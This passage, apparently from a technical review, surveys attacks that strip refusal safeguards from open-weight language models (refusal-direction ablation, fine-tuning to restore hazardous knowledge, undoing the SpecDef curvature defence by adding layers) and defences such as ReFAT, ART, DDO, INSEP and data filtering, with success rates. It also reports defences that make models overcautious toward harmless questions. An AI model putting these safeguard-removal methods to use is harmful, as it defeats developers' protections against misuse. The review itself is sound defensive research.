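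Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradient descent instead of averaging. They found whole cones of them, meaning sets of the form

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

in which removing any direction tends to suppress refusal. The $b_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and the cones had up to five dimensions.

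Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing one doesn't change how strongly the others appear in any layer, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing more of these at once kept raising the attack success rate, and removing four worked better than removing the single direction computed from averages. This is good evidence that the directions affect different parts of the mechanism. Removing four directions isn't much more complicated than removing one, since it changes each matrix by a matrix of rank at most four.

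Recognising harm and refusing also seem to be partly separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed its refusal. An edit that stops refusal may therefore leave much of the safeguard in place.

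Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, have more opportunities to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found that ablation increased harmful answers in all four models tested, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%, so refusal was harder to separate from ability. In one model, a small change to the opening sentence of the reasoning could determine whether it refused.

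*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases, using the same search effort for each, and found that the newer models were not consistently harder to edit. After edits that remove directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older model's. After an edit that adjusts each matrix by optimization, it ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Repeating an edit with a different random seed also changed the results considerably, and only the newer OLMo model's increase after removing directions clearly exceeded that variation.

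Even that increase may not mean much for security, because the remaining refusals depended partly on how well the attacker searched. Four of eight edited models that others had published refused less than the best models from Young's search. For the newer OLMo model, a public copy refused 0.7% of harmful requests, compared with 10.8% for Young's best version.

### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

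Kuo and colleagues conclude that the safeguards they tested leave the harmful knowledge from the model's original training in place. This is very plausible for refusal safeguards, because the edit uses no harmful answers, and a vector of a few thousand numbers computed from requests can't add knowledge of chemistry to a model. If an edited model explains something dangerous correctly, the model already had that knowledge and its earlier refusal was suppressing it.

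A harmful answer isn't necessarily knowledgeable, though. After the edit, a Llama 3 model wrote a defamatory article about a fictional president's heroin habit, which takes no special knowledge. A Gemma model asked for a bomb tutorial no longer refused, but apparently described a bath bomb made of baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, with essential oils for fragrance. Kuo and colleagues' judge only labeled each exchange as harmful or not, so their rates don't measure how accurate or useful the answers were.

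Measuring a model's ability directly can give a very different result from measuring its compliance. Young cites an experiment in which removing a direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

In a rough test based on Kuo and colleagues' data, removing refusal restored little of the ability that the TAR model had lost. The undefended model scored 68.0% on MMLU, while the TAR model scored 47.4% before a refusal edit and 48.4% after it. The edit recovered one of the 20.6 points lost, presumably because refusal had little to do with the loss.

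The same applies to hazardous knowledge that a developer has removed. If the facts aren't in the weights, a model without refusal can only guess. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR's refusal safeguard, so their results don't show how its biology safeguard would fare. The biology safeguard scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, and removing the refusal direction may not affect it.

Such a failure wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because something other than refusal could be blocking it. Qi and colleagues' recovery of chemistry and cybersecurity answers suggests that this is true of TAR. An edit along another direction might also release the knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) recommends attacks on weights and activations as stress tests. Tests of knowledge restriction need to include several kinds of attack and score the answers for accuracy. A correct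 answer after a refusal edit is strong evidence that the knowledge remains, but a wrong one could mean that the developer removed it, blocked it in another way or never put it there, as with filtered training data.

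## Whether slowing gradient descent can be made secure

Removing the refusal direction takes no gradients, so a defence that interferes with training can't prevent it. Restoring restricted knowledge usually does take training, and a developer might hope to make that training too slow to be worthwhile. Rosati and colleagues built a defence of this kind in February 2026. It stopped every training run in their main tests when set high enough. They also proved in that paper that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model several times larger.

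### Curvature and the number of steps

In the two-parameter example about adapters, one steep direction forced small steps in every direction. If the largest curvature is $\lambda$, gradient descent settles steadily at learning rates up to $1/\lambda$. It overshoots and oscillates at rates between $1/\lambda$ and $2/\lambda$, and diverges at rates above $2/\lambda$.

Standard theory turns this into a number of steps. Let $d$ be the distance from the starting weights to the solution. Plain gradient descent can bring the size of the gradient below $\epsilon$ in

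$$N = \frac{\lambda^2 d^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

steps. Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best guarantee possible for a method that uses only gradients, brings the loss within $\epsilon$ of its minimum in about $\sqrt{2\lambda d^2/\epsilon}$ steps if the loss is bowl-shaped. Raising the largest curvature 10,000-fold multiplies the first number by 100 million and the second by 100. Both formulas give a number of steps that is enough, though, so they don't prove that a particular model needs that many.

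Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow an attacker down. A developer could surround the released weights with bad local minima, but these are rare in large networks and hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training steps. The developer could increase $d$, but a pretrained model usually starts close to good weights for any new task. The remaining option is to raise $\lambda$.

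### The same function at any curvature

The earlier example $f(x) = abx$ shows that a developer can raise the curvature without changing what the model computes. Take half the squared error as the loss, with one data point at $x = 1$ and a target of 1:

$$L(a, b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$$

The fit is perfect whenever $ab = 1$. At those points the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

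and its largest curvature is $a^2 + b^2$. With $a = b = 1$ this is 2, so learning rates up to 1 are stable. With $a = 1000$ and $b = 0.001$ it is about a million, and the limit falls to two millionths.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved the same for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing the next layer by it leaves every output the same, but the right choice of number can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily high. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) reports a similar effect in networks with no activation functions, where shrinking one matrix enough makes the curvature arbitrarily high.

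Dinh and colleagues argued against a popular theory that networks generalize well when training ends in a flat region of the loss. If the same function can sit in a flat region or a sharp one, flatness alone can't explain how well it generalizes. They concluded that sharpness has no meaning apart from a stated parameterization. Although they weren't considering attackers, their conclusion also applies to a defence built on sharpness, which protects only one parameterization of the model when an attacker who has the weights can choose another.

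High curvature doesn't always make training slow, either. Suppose an attacker retrains the model with $a = 1000$ and $b = 0.001$ towards $ab = 2$, at a learning rate of one millionth. The first step changes $b$ from 0.001 to 0.002 and barely moves $a$, so the model reaches the target in one step. High curvature in some directions slows training when the attacker needs to make progress in directions where the curvature is low.

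### Spectral deformation

The defence is called SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. The singular values of a weight matrix $W$ are the scaling factors of the simple pieces that make it up. SpecDef multiplies the largest few by a number $\alpha$, and then inserts an extra layer $C$ that divides by $\alpha$ again:

$$\tilde{W} = MW, \qquad C = M^{-1}, \qquad C\tilde{W} = W$$

Here $M$ stretches the chosen output directions by $\alpha$ and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if $W$ scales one direction by 3 and another by 1, an $\alpha$ of 10,000 makes the first factor 30,000, and the new layer then divides the output in that direction by 10,000. Dinh and colleagues could compensate in the next existing layer, but this works only with certain activation functions, which most current language models don't use.

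Rosati and colleagues support the method with a lower bound on curvature. If some block of the Hessian is a product $PWQ$ that contains a weight matrix $W$, then

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \sigma(P)\,\sigma_1(W)\,\sigma(Q)\,\cos\theta_1\cos\theta_2$$

where $\sigma_1(W)$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the other two $\sigma$s are singular values of $P$ and $Q$, and the cosines measure how well the three matrices line up. When they line up badly the bound can fall to zero and say nothing. In a small three-layer network, raising $\sigma_1(W)$ from 1 to 1,000 raised the largest curvature from about 1.5 to 580 on average.

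The proof that SpecDef achieves this has a flaw, though probably not a serious one. The proof uses a block that contains the product of $\tilde{W}$ and $C$, which is the original $W$, so that block doesn't grow. The curvature does grow for changes to one matrix of the pair, as it does for $b$ when $a$ is large, and the test on the small network measured a block of that type.

### What happened to training

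In their main experiments, Rosati and colleagues scaled up the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen matrices of an eight-billion-weight Llama model. Scores on four standard benchmarks moved by at most one point, even with a multiplier of a billion. The method takes under 15 seconds to apply to ten layers of a 20-billion-weight model.

The first attack was meant to restore hazardous biology knowledge. An unlearning method called ELM had lowered the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to 20.4%. The attacker trained the model on 1,020 of those questions, and accuracy was measured on 255 others. Without SpecDef, accuracy passed 60% within 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at a multiplier of 10,000, all three runs at each of five learning rates diverged within 20 steps, and accuracy stayed near chance.

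A run ended and counted as diverged once the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled on ordinary text. Like Henderson and colleagues, Rosati and colleagues treat a ruined model as a success for the defender, since the attacker wanted a useful one. An attacker could avoid divergence by lowering the learning rate, but at rates below those tested, even unprotected models failed to learn in the time allowed.

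The result for refusal was weaker. When the attacker trained on harmful answers, a multiplier of 10,000 made all runs diverge only at the highest learning rate. At the lowest rate, 62% of answers were harmful after about 13 steps, on average, whereas the unprotected model needed 293 steps to get that far. The automatic judge sometimes mistakes garbled text for harmful text, so the true percentage may be lower. With a multiplier of a million, every run diverged.

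Stretching the weights too little can therefore help the attacker. The clearest case is a model already defended with RepNoise. After nearly 2,600 steps of training at the lowest learning rate, only 10% of its answers were harmful. When Rosati and colleagues added SpecDef with a multiplier of 1,000, the figure reached 70% after 40 steps, and no run diverged. TAR and SpecDef worked better together.

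LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b failed against SpecDef when its multiplier was 10,000, because every run diverged at all three learning rates. With a multiplier of 1,000, the attack reached 67% harmful answers in about 16 steps at the lowest learning rate. The attack on the unprotected model took 193 to 580 steps.

This is somewhat surprising, because in exact arithmetic SpecDef makes no difference to weights outside the altered pairs. In $f(x) = abcx$, the curvature for $c$ alone depends on the product $ab$, which SpecDef leaves unchanged. If the adapters changed only other matrices, the divergence must have come from rounding errors in the very large numbers that SpecDef creates. It would then depend on the number format as much as on curvature.

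Tests on an image generator also suggest that the number of stretched matrices matters. A concept-erasure method called ESD had removed most of the nudity from the generator's output, and the attacker tried to restore it with LoRA. Stretching one of the generator's 48 cross-attention matrices by a factor of 10,000 made no clear difference to the attack, but when 25 or all 48 were stretched, the attacker got no nudity. In a related test with Van Gogh's style, the strongest settings turned every image black.

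SpecDef also blocks harmless training, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. They hope later versions can target particular kinds of data. For now, a developer who publishes weights so that others can adapt them would have little reason to use SpecDef.

### Optimizers that take account of curvature

If steep directions are the problem, an attacker could use an optimizer that takes small steps in steep directions and large steps in gentle ones. Rosati and colleagues tried three such optimizers on the biology task. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate curvature directly, while Muon equalizes the size of an update across directions. All runs with Sophia diverged at a multiplier of 1,000, and all runs with AdaHessian diverged at 10,000. Muon did best, averaging 50% accuracy at a multiplier of 10,000 and its lowest learning rate, where only some runs diverged. Its runs did not all diverge until the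 multiplier reached 100,000.

These optimizers approximate curvature to save compute. On a toy problem with a small network, the curvature SpecDef added was mostly in interactions between different weights, which many such approximations ignore. Accuracy with one of them, KFAC, fell from 83.5% to 61.6% after SpecDef's change.

Rosati and colleagues also argue that SpecDef slows even Newton's method, which uses the whole Hessian. This is unconvincing because exact Newton's method takes equivalent steps under any linear change of coordinates. Once the extra layer exists, SpecDef is only such a change, since it replaces the pair $(I, W)$ with $(M^{-1}, MW)$. Their argument relies on a guarantee for Newton's method that gets worse when the Hessian changes quickly, but SpecDef can worsen the guarantee without slowing the method. In the toy problem, Newton's method had an accuracy of 62.5% before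 SpecDef and 62.1% after, although the accuracy before was already too low for the comparison to mean much. In practice, nobody can store the full Hessian of a model with eight billion weights, so the failure of the approximations matters more.

### The price of undoing it

The central theorem sets a limit on what the defender can gain. Suppose that a network has $n$ weight matrices and that the largest singular value among them is $M_{\max}$. An attacker can get the same function with every singular value at or below

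$$M_{\max}^{1/k}$$

by adding at most $(k-1)\,n$ linear layers. If $M_{\max}$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 4, the largest singular value falls to 10, at a cost of up to three new layers for each original one.

Turning this around, an attacker who can train with singular values up to $r$ needs

$$k \ge \frac{\ln M_{\max}}{\ln r}$$

With $r = 10$, a maximum of 10,000 needs $k = 4$ and a maximum of 100 million needs $k = 8$, so a defender who makes the obstacle 10,000 times larger only doubles the attacker's work.

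Rosati and colleagues tested this on the Llama model with a single stretched matrix. Training needed one added layer to work again at a multiplier of 100,000, two at a million and three at a billion. Accuracy then passed 60% within 130 steps.

They also stretched every eligible matrix in a small model with 360 million weights. SpecDef's own layers increased the total to 876 million. Undoing a multiplier of ten million increased it to 4.99 billion, raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and lengthened each training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This would inconvenience a hobbyist with one graphics card, but it wouldn't stop a group that already had the hardware for a model several times the size.

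The theorem shows what is sufficient for an attack, so it sets an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs but no lower limit. Rosati and colleagues consider attacks that need fewer resources unlikely, but they concede that someone who recognised SpecDef's extra layers could merge them into neighbouring layers, which would make the model smaller. A developer might try to disguise the extra layers, but the team didn't attempt this because the theorem would also apply to a disguised version.

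### Which defences the theorem covers

According to a second theorem, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, provided that the inputs have a maximum size and the activation functions don't amplify small differences much. These assumptions are mild, because training data always has a largest example and the usual activation functions meet the condition or nearly do. The formal proof covers simple feed-forward networks, and Rosati and colleagues extend it to transformers with a less formal argument.

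It is harder to tell how many defences work by raising curvature. According to the main text, the attack applies to "any" open-weight method that tries to maximize the time harmful training takes. The more careful claim in an appendix, that the framework doesn't rule out earlier defences "as a class", seems right. Both theorems concern changes that make the loss steeper without changing the model's function. TAR and the unlearning methods change the function, and the weight matrices they produce look ordinary. In the defended models that Rosati and colleagues examined, the average singular values were close to those of the undefended model.

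They suspect that most earlier defences work in nearly the opposite way to SpecDef, by making the loss on hazardous text almost flat in the directions the attacker needs, so that normal steps achieve little. To test this, they used a mild version of SpecDef as an attack, steepening the defended models' loss without making training diverge. The RMU model had failed to reach 60% accuracy in 510 steps, but now passed it in about 23. Training the RepNoise model had also failed after 510 steps, and now succeeded in 26.

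TAR fits this account less well. The same attack brought it to only 51% on average, and at least one run diverged. AdaHessian diverged on TAR at every learning rate tried. Both results are more consistent with the exploding gradients that Qi and colleagues found. If TAR has steep directions, though, they don't come from unusually large weight matrices.

The theorem rules out security for one well-defined family of defences. Most defences published before it fall outside that family, and the evidence against them is experimental.

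### Ten earlier defences at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues ran the biology attack on ten earlier defences while varying the learning rate by a factor of 30. Every defence failed at at least one learning rate. The table shows a selection of the results, with biology accuracy at the end of each attack. Each run stopped when accuracy passed 60% or after 510 steps.

| | Before the attack | Lowest learning rate | Highest learning rate |
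|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 60.9% after 10 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% after 120 | 67.1% after 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 | 65.1% after 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 | 65.0% after 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 | 61.8% after 66 |
| Filtered training data | 40.8% | not tested | 61.8% after 126 |

How secure TAR appears depends heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate, accuracy rose by less than two points in 510 steps, so a tester who used only that rate might have called the model secure. At the highest rate, the same model's defense failed in 66 steps.

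The last row is the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues. It resisted fine-tuning longest at the highest learning rate, and at the next rate down it reached only 47.6% in 510 steps. At lower rates even its unfiltered counterpart didn't learn, so the two can't be compared there. But the filtered model is a separate model trained from scratch, so filtering can't explain the whole gap between it and the Llama models.

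### Whether filtering escapes the limit

O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents by keyword. In a weaker version, a small classifier also reviewed the documents that the keywords flagged. The stronger, keyword-only filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a shorter final stage. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training, and they saw no loss of ability outside biology.

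The fine-tuning attacks on the filtered models included two runs of full fine-tuning and two with LoRA, so the reported resistance over about 300 million tokens of text wasn't limited to one way of updating the weights. Training on harmless encyclopedia articles also didn't raise the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

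The theorem doesn't apply to filtering, which works by keeping facts out of the weights rather than by making the loss steep. An attacker can't recover a fact that never entered the weights by changing coordinates or optimizers, and has to supply it instead. In the formula for the number of steps, filtering increases the distance $d$. Rosati and colleagues set that option aside because pretrained weights usually start close to a solution, but that assumption is much less safe for knowledge that the developer kept out of pretraining.

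It is then puzzling that the filtered model passed 60% in 126 steps. Those steps covered only about 750 multiple-choice questions, which seems far too few to teach the biology needed for 255 different ones. Some of the gain probably came from learning how the questions work. O'Brien and colleagues accidentally found something similar when they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology and scores often went up. They suspect that the text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Their own attacks used scientific text and were scored on questions chosen to be hard to guess, so their results don't really conflict with this one.

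Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering might obscure the gradients for harmful training. At a learning rate the filtered model had resisted, averaging each gradient over many more questions raised its score above 60% in around 200 steps. However, larger batches may also have let the attack process many more examples, which would explain the result without obscured gradients. Repeating the attack with the hard-to-guess questions would help show whether the model had recovered biology knowledge or test-taking skill.

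Filtering also only resists attackers up to a certain budget. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the bottleneck. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, even though they are a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous material. The need for data is a better obstacle than a slow optimizer because a larger model doesn't get around it. But it protects only information that is hard to obtain, and a single leaked dataset would remove much of the cost for everyone.

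An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using a passage that contained the answer. No combination of these defenses withstood an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the passage.

Filtering doesn't seem to help much with refusal either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which don't depend on specific knowledge. A developer who wants an open-weight model to keep refusing requests it can answer still has to rely on safeguards added after pretraining.

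## Whether training against more kinds of change closes the gap

Developers have to train an open-weight model to keep refusing, but removing the refusal direction undoes most such training. One defence is to simulate the removal during training and teach the model to refuse anyway, much as Tamirisa and colleagues patched TAR against a two-stage attack. Other groups have tried to make the direction harder to find. These defences can work well against the edits their developers anticipated, but most do little against other ways of changing the model.

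### Refusing without the refusal direction

ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) grew out of research on jailbreak prompts. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) collected prompts from four attack methods that had got past a model's safeguards. All four methods tended to move the model's activations opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations' component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks largely stopped working. Jailbreak prompts therefore seem to have roughly the same effect as directional ablation, but without direct access to the model's internals.

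This suggested a cheap form of adversarial training. Normally the defender has to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\delta}\; z_\theta(H + \delta)$$

where $H$ is the model's activations on a harmful request, $\delta$ is a change that an attacker might make to them, and $z$ measures how strongly the model then prefers refusing to complying. Searching for the most damaging $\delta$ takes many steps. ReFAT skips the search and removes the refusal direction, which Yu and colleagues found to be a good approximation to the worst change. It keeps re-estimating the direction from fresh samples of requests, removes it while the model processes the harmful ones, and trains the model to refuse them anyway.

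The resulting resistance can be narrow. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model trained with ReFAT. Removing the refusal direction from its activations succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. But an automated search over many versions of the weight edit succeeded on 85.3%, compared with 88.7% without the defence. ReFAT also made the model overcautious. It fully answered 60.4% of harmless questions that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process, compared with 94.8% for the undefended model.

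### Putting the edit into the training objective

Kuo and colleagues went further with abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the weight edit itself. ART estimates a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where the edit most increases the likelihood of harmful answers. It then computes the gradient that would make those answers less likely in the edited model and applies it to the unedited weights, a shortcut TAR also uses. A second loss keeps the unedited model refusing.

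Kuo and colleagues say that adding ART to existing defences reduces attack success by 10% to 20%, by which they mean percentage points. Elsewhere they call a fall from 76.6% to 50.4% a reduction of 26%, which is also in points; the relative reduction is 34%. The table shows their results for a Gemma model with one billion weights.

| | Edit succeeds, without ART | Edit succeeds, with ART | Harmless requests refused, without ART | Harmless requests refused, with ART |
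|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other defence | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

ART alone lowered the edit's success rate by 44 points, but it lowered the rate by only 16 points when added to SEAM and 21 when added to TAR. The edit also succeeded less often against ART alone than against either combination, so the protection from combined defences doesn't necessarily add up. The quality of answers to ordinary requests changed little.

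The attacker in these tests made one new estimate of the direction for each defended model. The tests don't cover an attacker who repeats the process or removes several directions. Simply starting the edited model's answer with a few compliant words raised the attack's success rate against ART alone from 49% to 67%.

### Giving the attacker a decoy

Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, leaves the refusal mechanism alone and interferes with the attacker's measurement of it. An attacker finds the refusal direction by subtracting average activations, so a large, irrelevant difference between harmful and harmless requests could dominate the result. DDO rewrites a few little-used neurons to create one. If $a$ is how far the neuron's input lies along the refusal direction, the neuron adds

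$$s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to the residual stream. Here $u$ is a decoy direction perpendicular to refusal, $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The neuron does almost nothing when $a$ is clearly negative, and its output grows roughly with the square of $a$ when $a$ is large and positive. Gradient descent chooses the decoy directions by repeatedly simulating the attack.

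The designs that Muhamed and colleagues rejected show why the decoy has to be nonlinear. One design rotated the refusal direction, and the attack still succeeded 68% of the time. Another pushed harmful activations towards random targets, and the attack succeeded 86% of the time. A linear decoy did worst, at 92%. On the same kind of test, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against the undefended model, so the last two designs gave no protection. In each case the attacker only had to recompute the difference of averages on the defended model.

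The linear decoy doesn't stop an attacker from removing the refusal signal. Suppose it adds 10 units along $u$ for every unit along the refusal direction. A harmful request that would have had the activation $(a, 0)$ now has $(a, 10a)$, and the attacker's estimate points along $(1, 10)$. Although this direction is almost entirely decoy, every harmful activation lies along it, so removing it takes each activation to $(0, 0)$ and removes the refusal signal along with the decoy.

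This example also limits what the theory behind DDO can promise. Muhamed and colleagues prove that, for a single estimated direction,

$$\text{overlap with refusal} \;\le\; \frac{\rho_{\mathcal R}}{\sigma_1 - \rho}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the decoy in the attacker's data, $\rho$ is the size of everything else there, and $\rho_{\mathcal R}$ is the part of $\rho$ that concerns refusal. In the example the bound is 1/(10 − 1), or about 0.11, and the linear decoy satisfies it while failing completely. A small overlap therefore isn't enough to preserve refusal. The squared term breaks the fixed ratio between decoy and refusal, but the case that this protects the model is experimental.

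In experiments, the defence worked well against a single removal. Across six model families with seven to nine billion weights, it cut the attack's success rate from between 67% and 91% to between 0% and 8%. One optimization run took about two minutes on one chip, whereas the trained defences took 1 to 15 hours. On Llama 3, the general knowledge score fell from 68.1% to 66.8%, the conversation score fell from 7.89 to 7.38 out of 10, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking questions that the model answered fell from 94.8% to 91.6%.

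Before any attack, the defended Mistral model refused 18% of harmful requests by a keyword count, down from 58%. Oddly, its rate of harmful answers, as scored by judge models, also fell, from 41% to 6%. The two measurements may have used different requests. If they used the same ones, many of the model's answers must have been neither recognisable refusals nor harmful, and those answers may not have been useful.

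### When the attacker estimates again

Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about DDO. Using more requests to estimate the direction didn't help, as the success rate stayed between 6% and 12% when the number of requests of each type rose from 32 to 1,024. The decoy therefore biases the estimate in a way that more data doesn't fix.

Removing the decoy and estimating again did help the attack, which reached a 65% success rate over eight rounds against a version of DDO with more varied decoys. In the same test, it reached 60% against ReFAT and 58% against RepBend, a defence that reshapes how a model represents harmful requests. The attack also degraded the DDO model, whose conversation score had fallen from 7.67 to 6.17 by the round with the highest success rate. Against the undefended model, one round achieved 73% and left the score at 7.47.

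Removing many directions at once was even more effective. Against the basic version of DDO, the attack's success rate rose from 4% with one direction removed to 39% with 16 and 79% with 32, which is almost the undefended rate. (In another of the paper's experiments, removing 16 directions from a similar version succeeded only 5% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) The automated search that defeated ReFAT succeeded 18% of the time.

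These tests also assume that the attacker can't get the original model. A developer could ensure this by releasing only the defended version, but a website that adds DDO to a model already in circulation can't, because anyone can download the original elsewhere.

### Making the two kinds of request overlap

INSEP tries to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, define separability along the estimated refusal direction as

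$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

where $p$ is how far a request's activation lies along that direction. INSEP trains an adapter to lower $d$ at the layers where it is highest. At every step it recomputes the direction and picks out the requests that are still easiest to tell apart. Other losses keep the model refusing what it refused before and answering what it answered before, and teach it to refuse even after a compliant opening.

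In a small Llama model, the gap between the two averages fell from 2.13 to 0.09, while the typical spread within each group rose from 0.39 to 1.33. Separability therefore fell from about 15 to less than 0.01. A linear classifier free to use any direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, as it must to refuse only the harmful ones. Removing the classifier's direction had almost no effect on the defended model's refusals, which shows that a direction can identify harmful requests without controlling how the model responds to them.

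Brugere and colleagues tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using four kinds of weight edit and an attack that starts the model's reply with compliant words. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.08 with INSEP and 0.50 without it. INSEP had little effect on utility in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, which scored 78.3% on general knowledge with INSEP and 78.2% without it. Wrong refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.1% to 6.4% in that model. Results were weaker on Mistral.

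In the main tests, the attacker's requests came largely from the same collections that INSEP had trained on. INSEP still kept harm low when the attacker estimated the direction from requests unlike those in its training data. In the small Llama model, harm was 0.03, compared with 0.49 without the defence. Attackers were more successful when they could also choose among several positions in the text at which to measure activations, and worst-case harm reached 0.33. Extending INSEP to those positions lowered it to 0.13, but took more than three times as many training steps. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who uses gradient descent to find a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended ones.

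### A better test of these defences

Brugere and colleagues complain that, in its original evaluation, every earlier defence in their survey had faced at most one attack from the family that edits out refusal. The attacks, in turn, had mostly been demonstrations on undefended models. (DDO faced several such attacks, but it appeared after they had run their tests, so nobody has compared it with INSEP directly.)

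Brugere and colleagues' own evaluation also accounts for chance. Training a defence and estimating a direction both involve random choices, and earlier studies had varied at most one of them. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times on each model, then ran the main edits on each trained model with three random seeds. The nine combinations show whether a good score comes from the defence, a lucky training run or an unlucky attack. On the Qwen model, a defence called AMRA, which disguises refusal activations, had a combined safety and usefulness score of 0.42 with a standard error of 0.20 across training runs, so a single run could have given a very different score. INSEP scored 0.86, with a standard error of 0.02. Three training runs are still few, and repeating the attack doesn't make up for that.

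The combined score matters because a low harm score can come from a broken model. One defence had the lowest harm score on the small Llama model, 0.003, but refused 86% of harmless requests. However, Brugere and colleagues ran every defence with its published settings, and tuning improved some of them considerably. Their finding that ReFAT was on average worse than no defence may partly reflect those untuned settings.

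### Routes that the training left out

If these methods produce general robustness, a model trained against one kind of change should also resist others. The table shows the clearest tests of this. The figures are attack success rates, except those for INSEP and CRL, which are harm scores from 0 to 1.

| Defence | What training targeted | Unseen attack | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
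| TAR | Full fine-tuning | Refusal edit | 99% | 83% |
| SEAM | Harmful fine-tuning | Refusal edit | 99% | 98% |
| Vaccine | Disturbed activations | Refusal edit | 99% | 79% |
| ART | Refusal edit | Fine-tuning | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| INSEP | Refusal edits and compliant openings | Fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| PATCHER | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| CRL | Attacks on inputs and embeddings | LoRA | 0.58 | 0.37 |

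The first four rows come from Kuo and colleagues' experiments on an eight-billion-weight Llama model. They suggest that training against fine-tuning sometimes gives modest protection against refusal edits, but that training against refusal edits gives none against fine-tuning. Brugere and colleagues found the same on their small Llama model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, all seven defences were within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four were worse. They left fine-tuning out of their main comparison partly because it defeated every defence and so didn't distinguish between them, but its success also gives attackers a good reason to use it.

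The last row shows the most encouraging result. Hossain and colleagues used a LoRA attack to check that their version of CRL worked, and it reduced harm by about a third, with similar helpfulness. CRL trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, which may be why it helped against an attack that wasn't used in training.

RepBend also reshapes representations, and it appears even more resistant on Llama 3. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, removing the refusal direction succeeded 4.8% of the time, and the automated search over weight edits succeeded 1.3%. They suggest that this kind of training spreads refusal across many weights. But on Mistral, removing the direction succeeded 81% of the time with RepBend, compared with 86% for the undefended model. They used a published RepBend model for Llama and trained their own for Mistral with a small search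 over settings, so better settings might have helped. Even so, a developer couldn't assume that resistance on one model would appear on another.

Adapters and full fine-tuning might seem close enough for resistance to carry over between them. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), is a test of this. It runs a long simulated attack with full fine-tuning, records the total change $\delta$ to the weights, and then uses that change for many training steps with the loss

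$$\alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is low when the model gives safe answers and $\alpha$ sets how much the attacked model counts. TAR has to simulate a new attack for every update, so reusing $\delta$ makes longer attacks affordable.

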